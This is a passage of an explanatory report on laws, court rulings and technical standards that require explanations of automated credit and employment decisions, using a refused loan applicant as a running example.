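Most of the newer laws cover more than credit, and they tend to describe the kind of explanation required instead of listing acceptable reasons. Each combines items an inspector can check off with terms that call for judgment.

| Law | Applies from | An inspector can tick | Needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | 25 May 2018 | Notice that automated decisions take place; a copy of the person's data on request; a route to a human reviewer | Whether information about the logic is "meaningful"; whether a decision rests "solely" on automation |
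| EU AI Act, Article 13 | 2 December 2027 for credit and employment systems, under the Digital Omnibus agreement | Instructions containing each listed item, such as accuracy figures and the provider's contact details | Whether the system is transparent enough for its user to interpret the output |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on the original timetable, with doubtful effect before December 2027 | A reply to the person's request | Whether the explanation is "clear and meaningful" and covers the "main elements" of the decision |
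| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | 20 November 2026 | Notice of the right; an explanation and a review on request | Whether the explanation is "clear and comprehensible"; whether the review was a real one |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | A notice within 30 days; instructions for getting more information and correcting data | Whether the language is plain; whether human review is meaningful and "commercially reasonable" |
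| Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026 | 5 October 2026 | Written information; proof of delivery; a reply to existing staff within 30 working days | Whether the account of criteria and operating rules is concrete enough |

Article 13 of the GDPR applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. For solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, all three require "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. As Douglas notes in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (2025), experts dispute what that phrase demands, and courts have begun to interpret it. Article 22 restricts these solely automated decisions and, where a contract or the person's consent permits them, gives the person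 the right to have a human intervene, to state her view and to contest the outcome. The GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation of the individual decision only in a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation but does not bind by itself.

If Ruth's bank were in the EU, the most useful provision for her would be the much plainer right, also in Article 15, to a copy of her personal data, normally within a month. The 60% figure is personal data, so the copy would include this fact that her letter left out, and Article 16 would let her have it corrected. An inspector can easily check whether the bank sent the copy, which shows that an easily checked duty can still give people useful information. The weakness is that Ruth has to think of asking for the copy.

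Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the computer's answer. The consumer can obtain an explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. These rights depend on national laws that put the directive into effect. They fit Ruth's needs unusually well, since she could use the explanation to find the wrong balance and the review to have her score run again. But the explanation must be "clear and comprehensible", which does not plainly require the lender to disclose the figures it held, and a lender could describe its logic well without mentioning them.

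### The AI Act's dates and its reach over credit

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to give instructions to the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and known risks, how to oversee it and, where applicable, what it can do to explain its outputs. Ruth would never see them, but a bank that doesn't understand its own system would struggle to explain it to her. Article 86 lets the person affected, such as Ruth, require the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

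The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. PwC's *La gestión algorítmica de personas y sus reglas* (2026) reports that the political agreement on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves that date to 2 December 2027. This delays Article 13 by sixteen months. The timing of Article 86 is less clear. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal postponed the chapter sections that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them, but left the later chapter containing Article 86 on the original timetable. Under that structure, the right to an explanation already exists, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. A lender could therefore reasonably argue that it can wait to answer requests, though a cautious one might answer them now.

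Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 86 covers credit scoring. It arguably does, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, and Article 86 excludes only one category on that list, critical infrastructure. The opposing argument is that Article 86(3) limits the right to situations where EU law does not already provide it, and the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive already give refused borrowers something similar.

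How much Article 86 adds depends on the type of loan. For an ordinary consumer loan, it probably adds little to Article 18(8). However, the directive does not cover mortgages, and the GDPR's provisions on logic apply only to solely automated decisions. Article 86 would therefore matter most to a mortgage applicant whom an employee turned down on a computer's recommendation, because that applicant might have no other right to an explanation.

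The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. If the bank's staff wrote the points table by hand, Ruth's scorecard probably isn't an AI system, and the Act wouldn't apply to it at all. Colorado's law has a broader definition, which includes technology that computes a score from personal data to help decide about someone.

### What Colorado requires after a refusal

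In 2024, Colorado became one of the first American states to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces that law with a narrower one about automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs, education and public benefits. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending legal challenge by x.AI could delay the start.

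Organisations must tell people in advance that they use an automated decision system, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within thirty days of an adverse decision, they must send a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's part in it. They must also explain how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. Compliance with these requirements is easy to check, but the description need not include the principal reasons for the decision. A landlord could write that a screening program scored the application and that the score led to the refusal, without naming any of the factors behind the score.

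The statute also refers to the principal factors in its definition of meaningful human review. A reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and the training to review it, must consider the relevant evidence, and must not simply default to the computer's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. Under the statute, then, a reviewer needs those factors to judge whether a decision was sound, but the organisation does not have to give them to the person deciding whether to ask for a review.

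The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describes a right to request meaningful human review, but the statute requires organisations to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". People can also have factual errors in their data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. That would help Ruth, whose complaint is about a fact. Someone whose data are correct but who thinks the score is unfair would have to rely on the review.

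The enacted wording of Colorado's AI Act lets lenders meet its notice rules with the notice they already send under federal law, provided that notice also satisfies Colorado's requirements. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* describes this provision as a limited safe harbour. Ruth's letter, with its three reason codes, would need at least a statement that a computer materially influenced the refusal and instructions for using her state rights. She would then get both the reasons that federal law requires and access to Colorado's process for correction and review.

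The attorney general must adopt rules to clarify the notices by 1 January 2027. The rules may include standards for describing the technology's role in a way that a consumer can reasonably understand. Such rules could turn some of the statute's requirements that call for judgment into checklist items.

### Spain's rules for workers

A 2021 amendment to Spain's Workers' Statute gave works councils the right to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions (BOE, 2021). A new decree adds a transparency duty owed to each individual worker. The labour ministry announced the government's approval on 8 September 2026 (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social, 2026), and the decree took effect on 5 October.

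Employers in Spain must tell staff in writing about any automated decision systems they use. If a system feeds into decisions about hours, tasks, pay, promotion, place of work or dismissal, they must also explain its guidelines, criteria and operating rules. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) draws on a legal briefing to set out the formalities. New employees must get the information before they start. Existing staff who lack it can ask for it, and the employer then has thirty working days to reply. The worker must be able to store and print the information, and the company must keep proof that it sent the document or that the worker received it.

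For some other terms of employment, a company can just refer to the law or a collective agreement. It cannot do this for its algorithms, which it must describe "in concrete terms". This makes it harder to comply with a stock paragraph, but someone has to judge what counts as concrete. The state employment service is due to publish a template, which could help employers be specific or could lead them all to use the same stock paragraph.

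According to the headline of Qué!'s *Desde hoy tu empresa debe explicarte el algoritmo laboral* (2026), companies must now explain to employees the algorithm that decides their shifts and pay. That is a fair summary, although the decree as Rijo describes it requires companies to explain the general rules rather than each decision. A warehouse worker could learn that the system assigns Sunday shifts according to availability, past attendance and forecast demand, but she would have to work out for herself why she worked four Sundays in a row. The decree's duties are also owed only to employees, so a job applicant rejected by a screening program would have to rely on data protection law.

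This is close to what Vredenburgh and Vaassen want for planning, but it is less useful for correcting mistakes. The worker might suspect that the system had recorded an absence wrongly, but she would need to see her attendance record to be sure.

### Technical standards

Laws leave much of the detail to engineers, who have written transparency standards of their own. IEEE 7001, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers approved in 2021, grades autonomous systems from level 0 (no transparency) to level 5. It does so separately for different groups, including users, the general public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, the levels are roughly these:

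| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Documentation with general principles and example scenarios |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | On request, a brief explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs |

A tester can check whether most of these functions exist by trying to use them. Level 4 would be very useful to Ruth. If the bank's website let her enter her own details, she could type in card use of 20%, see an approval and suspect an error in her file, much as she could with a published scorecard. However, the standard's "user" might be the bank employee who operates the system, in which case a bank could reach level 4 without offering the function to applicants. A tester who finds that the function works also doesn't know whether its answers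 match those of the model that makes the real decisions, because the website might run a simplified copy.

ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a taxonomy of the information that people might need about an AI system. It names and defines items concerning the system's context, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets, and relates them to the purposes of different groups. If a bank and its software supplier use these definitions in a contract that requires a description of the training data, both sides will know what that includes. The standard does not specify which items a given document should contain, so an auditor can use it to see which items are missing but needs another source to decide which ones should have been included.

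In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a simpler form of documentation called a model card. This short document describes a trained model under nine headings, including its intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. The main innovation was to report performance separately for different groups of people. One of the original examples, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gives error rates by age and gender. A card for the scorecard at Ruth's bank could show that it wrongly refuses young applicants more often than old ones, which no individual letter could show. Anyone can check that a card has all nine sections, but the developer chooses which groups and measures to report, so a complete card can still omit a comparison that would embarrass the developer.

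Technical standards can acquire legal force. Under the AI Act, a supplier that follows a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. This presumption applies to requirements for high-risk systems, such as Article 13, but not to Article 86. A bank therefore could not use a certificate for its software to prove that it had given Ruth a clear and meaningful explanation.

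### What a text can show about practice

The text of a law or standard is the best evidence of what an organisation must do, when the duty starts and who can enforce it. Readers can use it to correct secondhand accounts, as the condition on Colorado's credit provision shows. The text can also show that a practice is lawful but unhelpful. For example, the American commentary expressly permits a letter that names a factor without explaining how that factor affected the decision.

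People would have to collect and read the notices to find out whether lenders and employers comply and whether anybody uses the rights in them. But a statute contains some clues about how much pressure organisations will feel to comply. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new notice duties, so people who never received a notice cannot sue under the law for that failure. Until 2030, an organisation generally gets sixty days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, if a fix is possible and the violation was neither knowing nor repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

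Some texts also require records and reports that researchers will need later. Colorado's organisations must keep records that demonstrate their compliance for at least three years, and Spanish employers must keep proof of delivery. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office has filed and how many organisations it has given time to correct problems. A low number could mean that most organisations comply, or that less than half of one person's working time was not enough to check whether they do.

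## Arguments over whether standards can capture meaningful explanation

Most newer laws leave someone to decide what counts as "meaningful" or "clear". Lawmakers could replace those words with exact requirements, but scholars disagree about whether that would help or hurt people like Ruth.

### The case for written standards

Ruth did best when a bank employee rang her and went through the four figures. But the employee didn't have to ring. A busier one might have skipped the call, and one who found Ruth difficult might have cut it short. If a rule requires every refusal letter to list the figures the bank used, Ruth learns about the 60% whoever is on duty, and applicants who are too embarrassed to ask also see their figures.

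An exact rule is also easier to enforce. A regulator can take a thousand letters, count the ones without figures and fine the bank. If the rule requires only that letters be meaningful, the bank can argue about each one. When every lender has to disclose the same items, researchers can compare them with each other and over time.

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) explain why relying on an organisation's goodwill is risky. They treat public agencies and some companies as agents of the public, and agents may put their own interests first. An organisation that wants to hide bias or poor work can say that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help applicants game the system. This is sometimes true, but outsiders can't tell without seeing some of the information. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that organisations should not choose what they disclose.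 They add that a law can require different disclosures to different audiences, so a regulator might see details that competitors do not.

Standards also suit automated decisions because one programming error can affect everyone in the same position. Testing the program therefore makes more sense than waiting for each person to appeal. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that automation makes parts of the traditional hearing ineffective and that systematic quality control could partly replace them. Colorado's benefits computer had issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions since 2004. Citron's proposals included audit trails, testing, and training for hearing officers on how automated systems make errors.

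### One text for many readers

*Transparency you can trust* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) argues that organisations should tailor transparency to the people receiving it, who differ in what they know and what they want to do, and that an explanation should be judged from the perspective of the person who asks for it. Ruth might have several purposes. To correct an error, she needs the figures the bank held. To plan, she needs to know how many points a higher income would add. To judge whether the refusal was fair, she needs to know why the bank counts length of credit history at all. A rule could require all of this in one letter, but the letter would then be long enough for her to miss the 60%.

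The philosophy behind this objection still leaves room for rules. The philosopher Peter Achinstein held that an explanation answers somebody's question in a particular context. But according to *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021), he accepted that people can follow set instructions to explain specific things in specific contexts. The law often takes a similar approach. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, point out that a legal explanation may address an "average" customer, and need not be in the recipient's native language if another language is legally binding.

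This objection therefore works against a single standard for all automated decisions, but much less well against one for refused loans, where most people's questions are fairly easy to predict. It also shows that a rule about what an explanation must contain cannot guarantee understanding, because an accountant and someone who struggles with percentages might learn very different things from the same letter.

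### Symbolic compliance

A company can also follow a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making* (Waldman, 2019) applies the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to the ban on job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so their compliance staff filled in the details with training courses, written policies, checklists and diversity offices, many of which had little effect. Edelman calls these symbolic structures. As they became common, judges began to treat them as good practice and then as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law.

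Waldman expects the same to happen with impact assessments, published code and explanations of automated decisions. A company could answer a complaint by producing the paperwork, and a court might accept it without asking whether the system was fair. In Ruth's case, the bank could show that every letter went out on time with accurate reason codes.

Waldman also worries that a procedure can make further reform seem unnecessary, and draws a comparison with *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 ruling that gave poor Americans accused of crimes the right to a lawyer. The legal scholar Paul Butler argued that this right made the criminal justice system look fair and drew attention away from the burden it still placed on the poor. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, sees a similar danger in public benefits. An explanation of why an algorithm denied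 someone's claim may satisfy "formal transparency" without revealing where the data came from or what commercial interests shaped the system.

Edelman's evidence comes from workplace discrimination. Waldman reports a similar pattern in privacy law, but for automated decisions the argument is a prediction. It also supports exact standards, because employers could invent their own version of compliance only where the law was vague. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports the same worry from eight European specialists in law, compliance and AI. Several expected companies to choose "superficial" explanations because the AI Act doesn't specify what it requires, and one said that explicit standards would greatly improve transparency. The group was small, and most of its members worked in private companies that would benefit from legal certainty, but they agree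 with Edelman that vague law is the cause.

### When the measure becomes the target

Exact standards have a different weakness, because an organisation can do what the standard measures and nothing else. Suppose a regulator grades refusal letters by reading age. Ruth's bank could write: "Your income is low. Your credit history is short. Your card use is high." That would score better than a letter with percentages in it, but it wouldn't help Ruth find the error. Heald described the same problem in government budgets, where ratings kept improving while real openness declined. Computer scientists have also shown that an organisation can manipulate an explanation to hide what its model relies on.

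Waldman would have independent experts test the systems and would no longer accept documents as proof. The model for these tests is Gender Shades, a 2018 project in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men. Waldman wants regulators to run similar tests for equality, privacy and other values, and to bar the use of systems that fail.

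But a maximum error rate for each group is also a written standard that somebody can check. Waldman objects to treating a company's procedures as proof of fairness, which leaves room for standards based on what the system does. Such tests, like Taylor's proposal to judge systems by their outcomes, are better at finding patterns than at correcting a single decision like Ruth's.

### Górski's case for legal justification

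In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that the problem is what organisations explain. Górski calls technical explanations of credit scores a "regulatory fiction" because they formally comply with transparency rules but have no real effect. Developers created methods such as SHAP and LIME to improve their models, and the output means little to most borrowers. When researchers showed lawyers texts in which these methods had highlighted the passages that influenced a model, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them.

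The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the set of reasons that support it. A judge may reach a verdict partly by intuition, but the written judgment has to give the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, and isn't expected to describe the judge's thought process. Górski adds that a Polish court that relies on an expert witness cannot justify its ruling just by saying that the expert decided it. In the same way, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal by pointing to a credit score.

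Górski concludes that lenders owe borrowers a legal justification, and that the "explanation" in the EU's Consumer Credit Directive already means this. This justification would contain the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and the reasoning that leads from them to the decision. Ruth's letter would then state that the bank recorded her card use as 60% and treated this as a sign of risk. It would also cite the directive's requirement that lenders assess people on "relevant and accurate" information, which would give her grounds to challenge the 60% figure, because it is wrong.

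That would be a great improvement, though she needs the figure to find the mistake, and a technical explanation could include that too. Górski also overstates the case in arguing that people would learn nothing usable even if lenders disclosed their models' weights. This may be true of a neural network with millions of weights, but Ruth could add up the points on her scorecard in a minute.

The comparison with judges is also limited because the judge who writes the reasons that an appeal court examines also made the decision. A bank's justification might have nothing to do with how the computer reached the score, and the same is true of reasons written by a second program, which some philosophers would allow. Górski suggests that language models might write these justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules because the models can invent facts. If so, a bank could send thousands of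 plausible letters at almost no cost, which would be symbolic compliance on a large scale. Somebody would still need the technical explanation to check that the stated reasons were the real ones.

Górski's proposal is compatible with standards. It relies partly on European guidelines that list five things a justification needs: the categories of data, why they are pertinent, how the organisation built any profile of the person, why that profile is relevant, and how it affects the decision. An inspector can check that a justification covers all five, but a lawyer still has to judge whether the reasons are good enough, as with reasons written by a court.

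### Scoring the text of an explanation

Some researchers have tried to build the missing standard. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, set out to measure how much a text explains without asking anybody to read it. They follow Achinstein in treating an explanation as a set of answers to questions, and call their measure the degree of explainability, or DoX. It works as follows:

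1. Someone lists the aspects that need explaining, such as the result of an application and the factors that could change it.
2. The software turns each aspect into standard questions: what, why, how, when, who and so on.
3. It splits the text into short statements and removes near-duplicates.
4. A language model estimates how well each statement answers each question, by comparing numerical representations of the two.
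5. The software adds up these estimates, ignoring very low ones, and averages the totals over all the aspects and questions.

In symbols, the average score is

$$\frac{1}{|A|\,|Q|}\sum_{a\in A}\;\sum_{q\in Q}\;\sum_{d\in D_a}p(d,q_a)$$

where $A$ is the list of aspects, $Q$ is the list of question types, $D_a$ is the set of statements about aspect $a$, and $p(d,q_a)$ is the estimate of how well statement $d$ answers question $q$ about $a$. In one example, the topic is heart disease and the text says that angina happens when part of the heart does not get enough oxygen. It scores 0.29 overall, with 0.57 for "why" and nothing for "who". A sentence about getting an article accepted by a journal scores zero.

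The researchers tried the measure on a demonstration loan-approval system. The page with only the decision scored 0.46, and adding a list of the most important factors raised the score to 1.52. The score should have risen, but the fuller page scored almost as high for "where" (1.46) as for "why" (1.53), although a list of credit factors has little to do with places. The measure seems to reflect whether the text is on topic more than which questions it answers.

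Two studies then compared the scores with results from people. In the first, 103 people recruited online took a quiz about the loan system. Half saw only the basic page, which scored 1.19 on the aspects covered by the quiz. The other half could also click through to material from 58 web pages, which raised the score to 18.75. This group did significantly better on the five questions that could not be answered from the basic page. In the second study, 89 students used a system that predicts heart disease, and those with the extra material again did better on questions that could not be answered from the basic page.

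The two studies are weak evidence for the measure. They show that people answer more questions correctly when the answers are available to them, which almost any measure of information would predict. Each study also compared only one low score with one high score, so neither can show whether a text that scores 12 is better than one that scores 9. In the heart disease study, an interactive guide and a document of more than fifty pages got the same score because they contained the same material. Sovrano and Vitali accept that presentation can matter in ways their score does not capture.

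They nevertheless suggest that DoX could help assess legal compliance and serve as a cheaper alternative to studies with people. It has two serious gaps for that purpose. It does not test whether the text is true, so "your card use is 60%" should score about as well as "your card use is 20%". It also adds up the contributions of separate statements, so a longer text generally scores higher. Ruth's bank could greatly raise its score by attaching fifty pages about how credit scoring works, without telling her what it held on file. A regulator could reduce the problem by listing "the applicant's recorded card use" as a required aspect, but an inspector could then look for the figure without using DoX.

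### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

The 2026 work by Sovrano and colleagues rates the methods that produce explanations instead of the resulting text. It covers ten widely used methods and four articles of the AI Act (11, 13, 14 and 86), with Articles 13 and 14 treated together. The researchers first worked out which properties these articles demand. They read Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, as requiring three things:

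- **Faithfulness:** the explanation includes the features that influenced the output and no others.
- **Robustness:** similar cases get similar explanations, and nobody can easily manipulate the results.
- **Brevity:** the explanation mentions only a few features.

The researchers then rated each method from 1 to 5 on each component of these properties. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and they reviewed the drafts against published studies and changed every rating. A formula turns the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. It gives full weight to components the law makes mandatory and half weight to those it partly requires, then averages the scores for the three properties.

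Six of the methods have the following published ratings for Article 86. Anchors finds short if-then rules, RuleSHAP uses SHAP to build a set of rules, CEM looks for the smallest set of features that would keep or change a decision, and DiCE produces several counterfactuals.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
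| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Anchors ranks second even though its stability rating is 1, meaning it lacks this property entirely. The researchers themselves read Article 86 as making stability mandatory. Averaging lets a method make up for missing a legal requirement by being brief, which legal requirements don't usually allow. A minimum score for each mandatory component would fix this, but it would also rule out CEM and DiCE, which have the same stability rating.

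The researchers raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the order of the best methods stayed the same. But the ratings involve more judgment than the weights, and small changes to them can matter. RuleSHAP would overtake Anchors if its rating for brevity rose from 3 to 4.

The scores could help an engineer choose a method, but Sovrano and colleagues say the scores do not prove compliance. They deliberately left out how an organisation presents an explanation, and they did not test the scores on people affected by decisions. They also rated methods in general, so a bank that used SHAP badly would get the same score as one that used it well. Even if Ruth's bank used SHAP perfectly, it would correctly show that card use lowered her score by five points compared with the average applicant, without showing that the calculation used the wrong balance.

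### Borrowing a definition of "meaningful"

Another approach uses existing technical standards to interpret the legal wording. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to know the procedure and principles an organisation applied to their data, as Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) explains. *Going Beyond “Computer Says No”* (2026), an article in the *Tilburg Law Review*, argues that the court left open what makes this information "meaningful". The article uses ideas from computer science and American standards agencies to propose concrete guidelines.

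A likely source for such guidelines is a 2021 document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology setting out four principles for explainable AI. It treats an explanation as meaningful if the intended audience can understand it, and lists accuracy as a separate principle. A court could use that distinction to reject a letter that is easy to read but inaccurate.

Guidelines of this kind do not produce a score, so they avoid some of the problems of the two measures. Lenders could use them as goals, and judges could use them as a shared vocabulary. However, American technical standards do not bind European courts. If "meaningful" means that the audience understands, someone still has to check whether Ruth understands the explanation.

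### Standards for process

A standard can give people the means to find out what they want to know without defining a good explanation, as the right to a copy of one's data does. The bank doesn't have to guess why Ruth wants the copy, which removes much of the difficulty of serving different readers. Symbolic compliance is also harder because an inspector can compare the copy with the bank's records and see whether the 60% is there. A bank could still bury the figure in forty pages of codes, so the rule might also require it to mark the items that affected the score.

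A right to try other inputs, as the function at level 4 of IEEE 7001 allows, would let people ask their own questions, whether they want to find an error or plan ahead. An inspector could check that the bank's tool matched its real model by running several hundred past applications through the tool and comparing the results with the bank's actual decisions.

Lenders would object that people could use such a tool to copy the scorecard or cheat. If the tool showed Ruth's total, she could change one entry at a time and work out the points for each. The bank could limit attempts or show only "approve" or "refuse". Cofone and Strandburg also define gaming narrowly, excluding people who use the information to become better qualified or to avoid a refusal they don't deserve. An applicant who lies about her income is cheating, but the bank can ask for payslips.

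A deadline for a reasoned reply would help people who have found something to dispute. An inspector can easily check that a reply arrived within thirty days, but Waldman's argument suggests that many replies would be standard paragraphs. The rule could make standard paragraphs harder to use by requiring each reply to state the fact in dispute, the evidence the bank checked and the result of running the score again. In Ruth's case, the bank would have to write that the card company had confirmed a balance of 20% of her limit and that her new score was 80. A bank that had checked nothing would have to make up these details, and an inspector could find that they were false.

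All of these rights depend on individuals using them. The Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions* makes a related point about California's new rules on automated decisions, which become mandatory in January 2027 and give individual workers a right to know about the systems that affect them. Each worker sees only her own case, so she may never learn that a system gives everyone over fifty the worst shifts.

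To find patterns like that, Cofone and Strandburg would have organisations report how often their systems are wrong, in which direction and for which groups. An organisation with a large imbalance would have to disclose more unless it could justify the imbalance. Reporting error rates reveals no trade secrets and does not help anyone cheat. The method is harder to apply to lending, because a bank finds out when someone it approved fails to repay but usually doesn't learn whether someone it refused would have repaid. It therefore has the least information about wrongful refusals, which are the errors that matter most to people like Ruth.

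### Standards for results

A performance standard would test whether people can do something useful with an explanation. To test whether an explanation helps people correct mistakes, testers could have volunteers learn an invented person's finances and then read a refusal letter based on a file about that person. Half the files would contain one deliberately wrong figure. The volunteers would have to say whether they would challenge the decision and on what grounds.

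Suppose that testers tried three letters, each with 100 readers whose file had an error and 100 whose file was correct. The results might look like this:

| Letter | Readers who object when there is an error | Readers who object when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Reason codes only | 30 | 28 |
| Reason codes and the bank's figures | 75 | 8 |
| Reason codes and a warning that files often contain mistakes | 70 | 68 |

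The test has to include correct files because about seven in ten readers of the letter with the warning complain whether or not there is a mistake. Without those files, that letter would look almost as good as the one with the figures. A standard could set a minimum for the share of planted errors that readers find and a maximum for false alarms.

This would meet several of the objections to formal standards. It allows for differences between readers, because testers can report results separately for people who struggle with numbers or are reading in a second language. Fifty extra pages would probably lower the bank's result. If a regulator chose the testers, the bank could not pass by producing its own paperwork. Sovrano and Vitali used quizzes with a similar form, but they asked people to recall or look up facts about credit, not to judge whether a decision was wrong.

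Companies could still prepare for the test. If testers always planted errors in card balances, the bank might print the balance in bold and leave out everything else. The testers would therefore need to vary the errors and keep them secret. The test would also be expensive, and it would check a type of letter rather than every letter the bank sends. Volunteers who have just memorised a set of finances may be better at spotting a wrong figure than Ruth, who has to remember what she owed last spring.

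It is also easier to test whether people can find a wrong figure than whether they can recognise a bad reason. Testers could assess the kind of justification Górski wants by giving debt advisers letters in which some of the reasons are unlawful or do not follow from the facts, and counting how many of those reasons the advisers catch. The advisers would miss lawful, sensible reasons that were not the bank's real ones, because only someone with access to the bank's records could detect them.

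## What courts and regulators have required

Between 2016 and 2018, lawyers argued over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. In 2016, the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the new law would effectively create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not. They pointed out that the GDPR explicitly mentions explaining a decision only in its preamble, and that organisations must provide some of the "meaningful information about the logic involved" when they collect data, before there is any decision to explain. On this reading, Ruth could learn roughly how the bank's system works but not why it refused her. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in 2017 that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. In February 2018, European data protection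 authorities took a middle position, issuing guidelines that said organisations should find simple ways to convey the reasons or criteria behind a decision but need not always disclose the full algorithm. The guidelines did not bind judges, and the EU's highest court did not settle the matter until 2025.

### Who owes the explanation

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, sells lenders and shops scores that estimate how likely people are to pay. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA to delete an entry and let her see her data. According to the news site Aussiedlerbote, SCHUFA gave her the score and some general information about the calculation, but not the exact method. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. If that was right, SCHUFA had no duty to explain the score, and the bank had a duty it couldn't meet because it didn't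 know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a decisive part in what a lender or other customer then does. A credit bureau can therefore owe the explanation even though it doesn't grant or refuse loans itself. Ruth's bank uses its own scorecard, so she can ask the bank. If the bank had bought her score from a bureau and followed it, she could have asked the bureau.

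The ruling did not specify how a refused customer could prove that the bank had relied on the score, and national courts have since disagreed about this.

### The €10 phone contract

The main ruling on what an explanation must contain came from a case in Austria. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The refusal is puzzling because, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

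CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and an Austrian court later found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't. The decision did not specify what the company had to send her, and when she tried to have it enforced, the Vienna authorities considered that the company had already done enough. She challenged that view, and in February 2022 the Vienna Administrative Court decided to refer the question to the CJEU, which gave its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on 27 February 2025.

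*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press summary of its ruling, states that the explanation "must enable the data subject to understand and challenge the automated decision". To meet this test, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The ruling settles the 2016 dispute in favour of a right to an explanation of the individual decision, at least where the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply.

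The word "actually" means that reasons a second program made up afterwards would fail this test, however sensible they were. The court has in effect made faithfulness a legal requirement, though it did not say how to measure it.

The court also held that an organisation cannot comply just by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested, but did not require, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the court did not use that term.

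Ruth's bank could respond to the ruling in several ways:

| What the bank sends | Likely result under the CK test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three reason codes | Fails | They name kinds of data but do not show how the bank used them |
| The program's source code | Fails | Most customers could not understand it |
| A record of every operation the computer performed | Fails | It is too long to be concise |
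| Her four figures, the points for each and the pass mark | Probably passes | She can follow how each figure counted |
| Her four figures and a statement that card use under 30% would have brought approval | Probably passes | It shows the data used and follows the court's suggestion |

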